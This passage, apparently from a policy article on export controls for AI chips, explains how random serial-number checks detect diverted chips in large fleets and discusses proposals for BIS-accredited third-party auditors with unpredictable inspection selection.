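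A larger fleet doesn't need more random checks to detect the loss of a given share of its chips. But the checks are still unlikely to catch small diversions. In a fleet of 3 million, 300 checks have a 95 percent chance of revealing a diversion of 30,000 chips, but only about a 0.5 percent chance of revealing a diversion of 50.

Outside auditors could do some of the work. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to accredit private firms, though no such system exists yet. CSET proposes that a BIS-certified third party run the landmark and reporting servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Inspections raise the same concern, because an owner who picks the auditor, the date and the racks to be inspected controls everything that should be unpredictable. BIS could let owners pay for the audit but assign the auditor and randomly select the serial numbers to check itself, which would take very little staff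 time.
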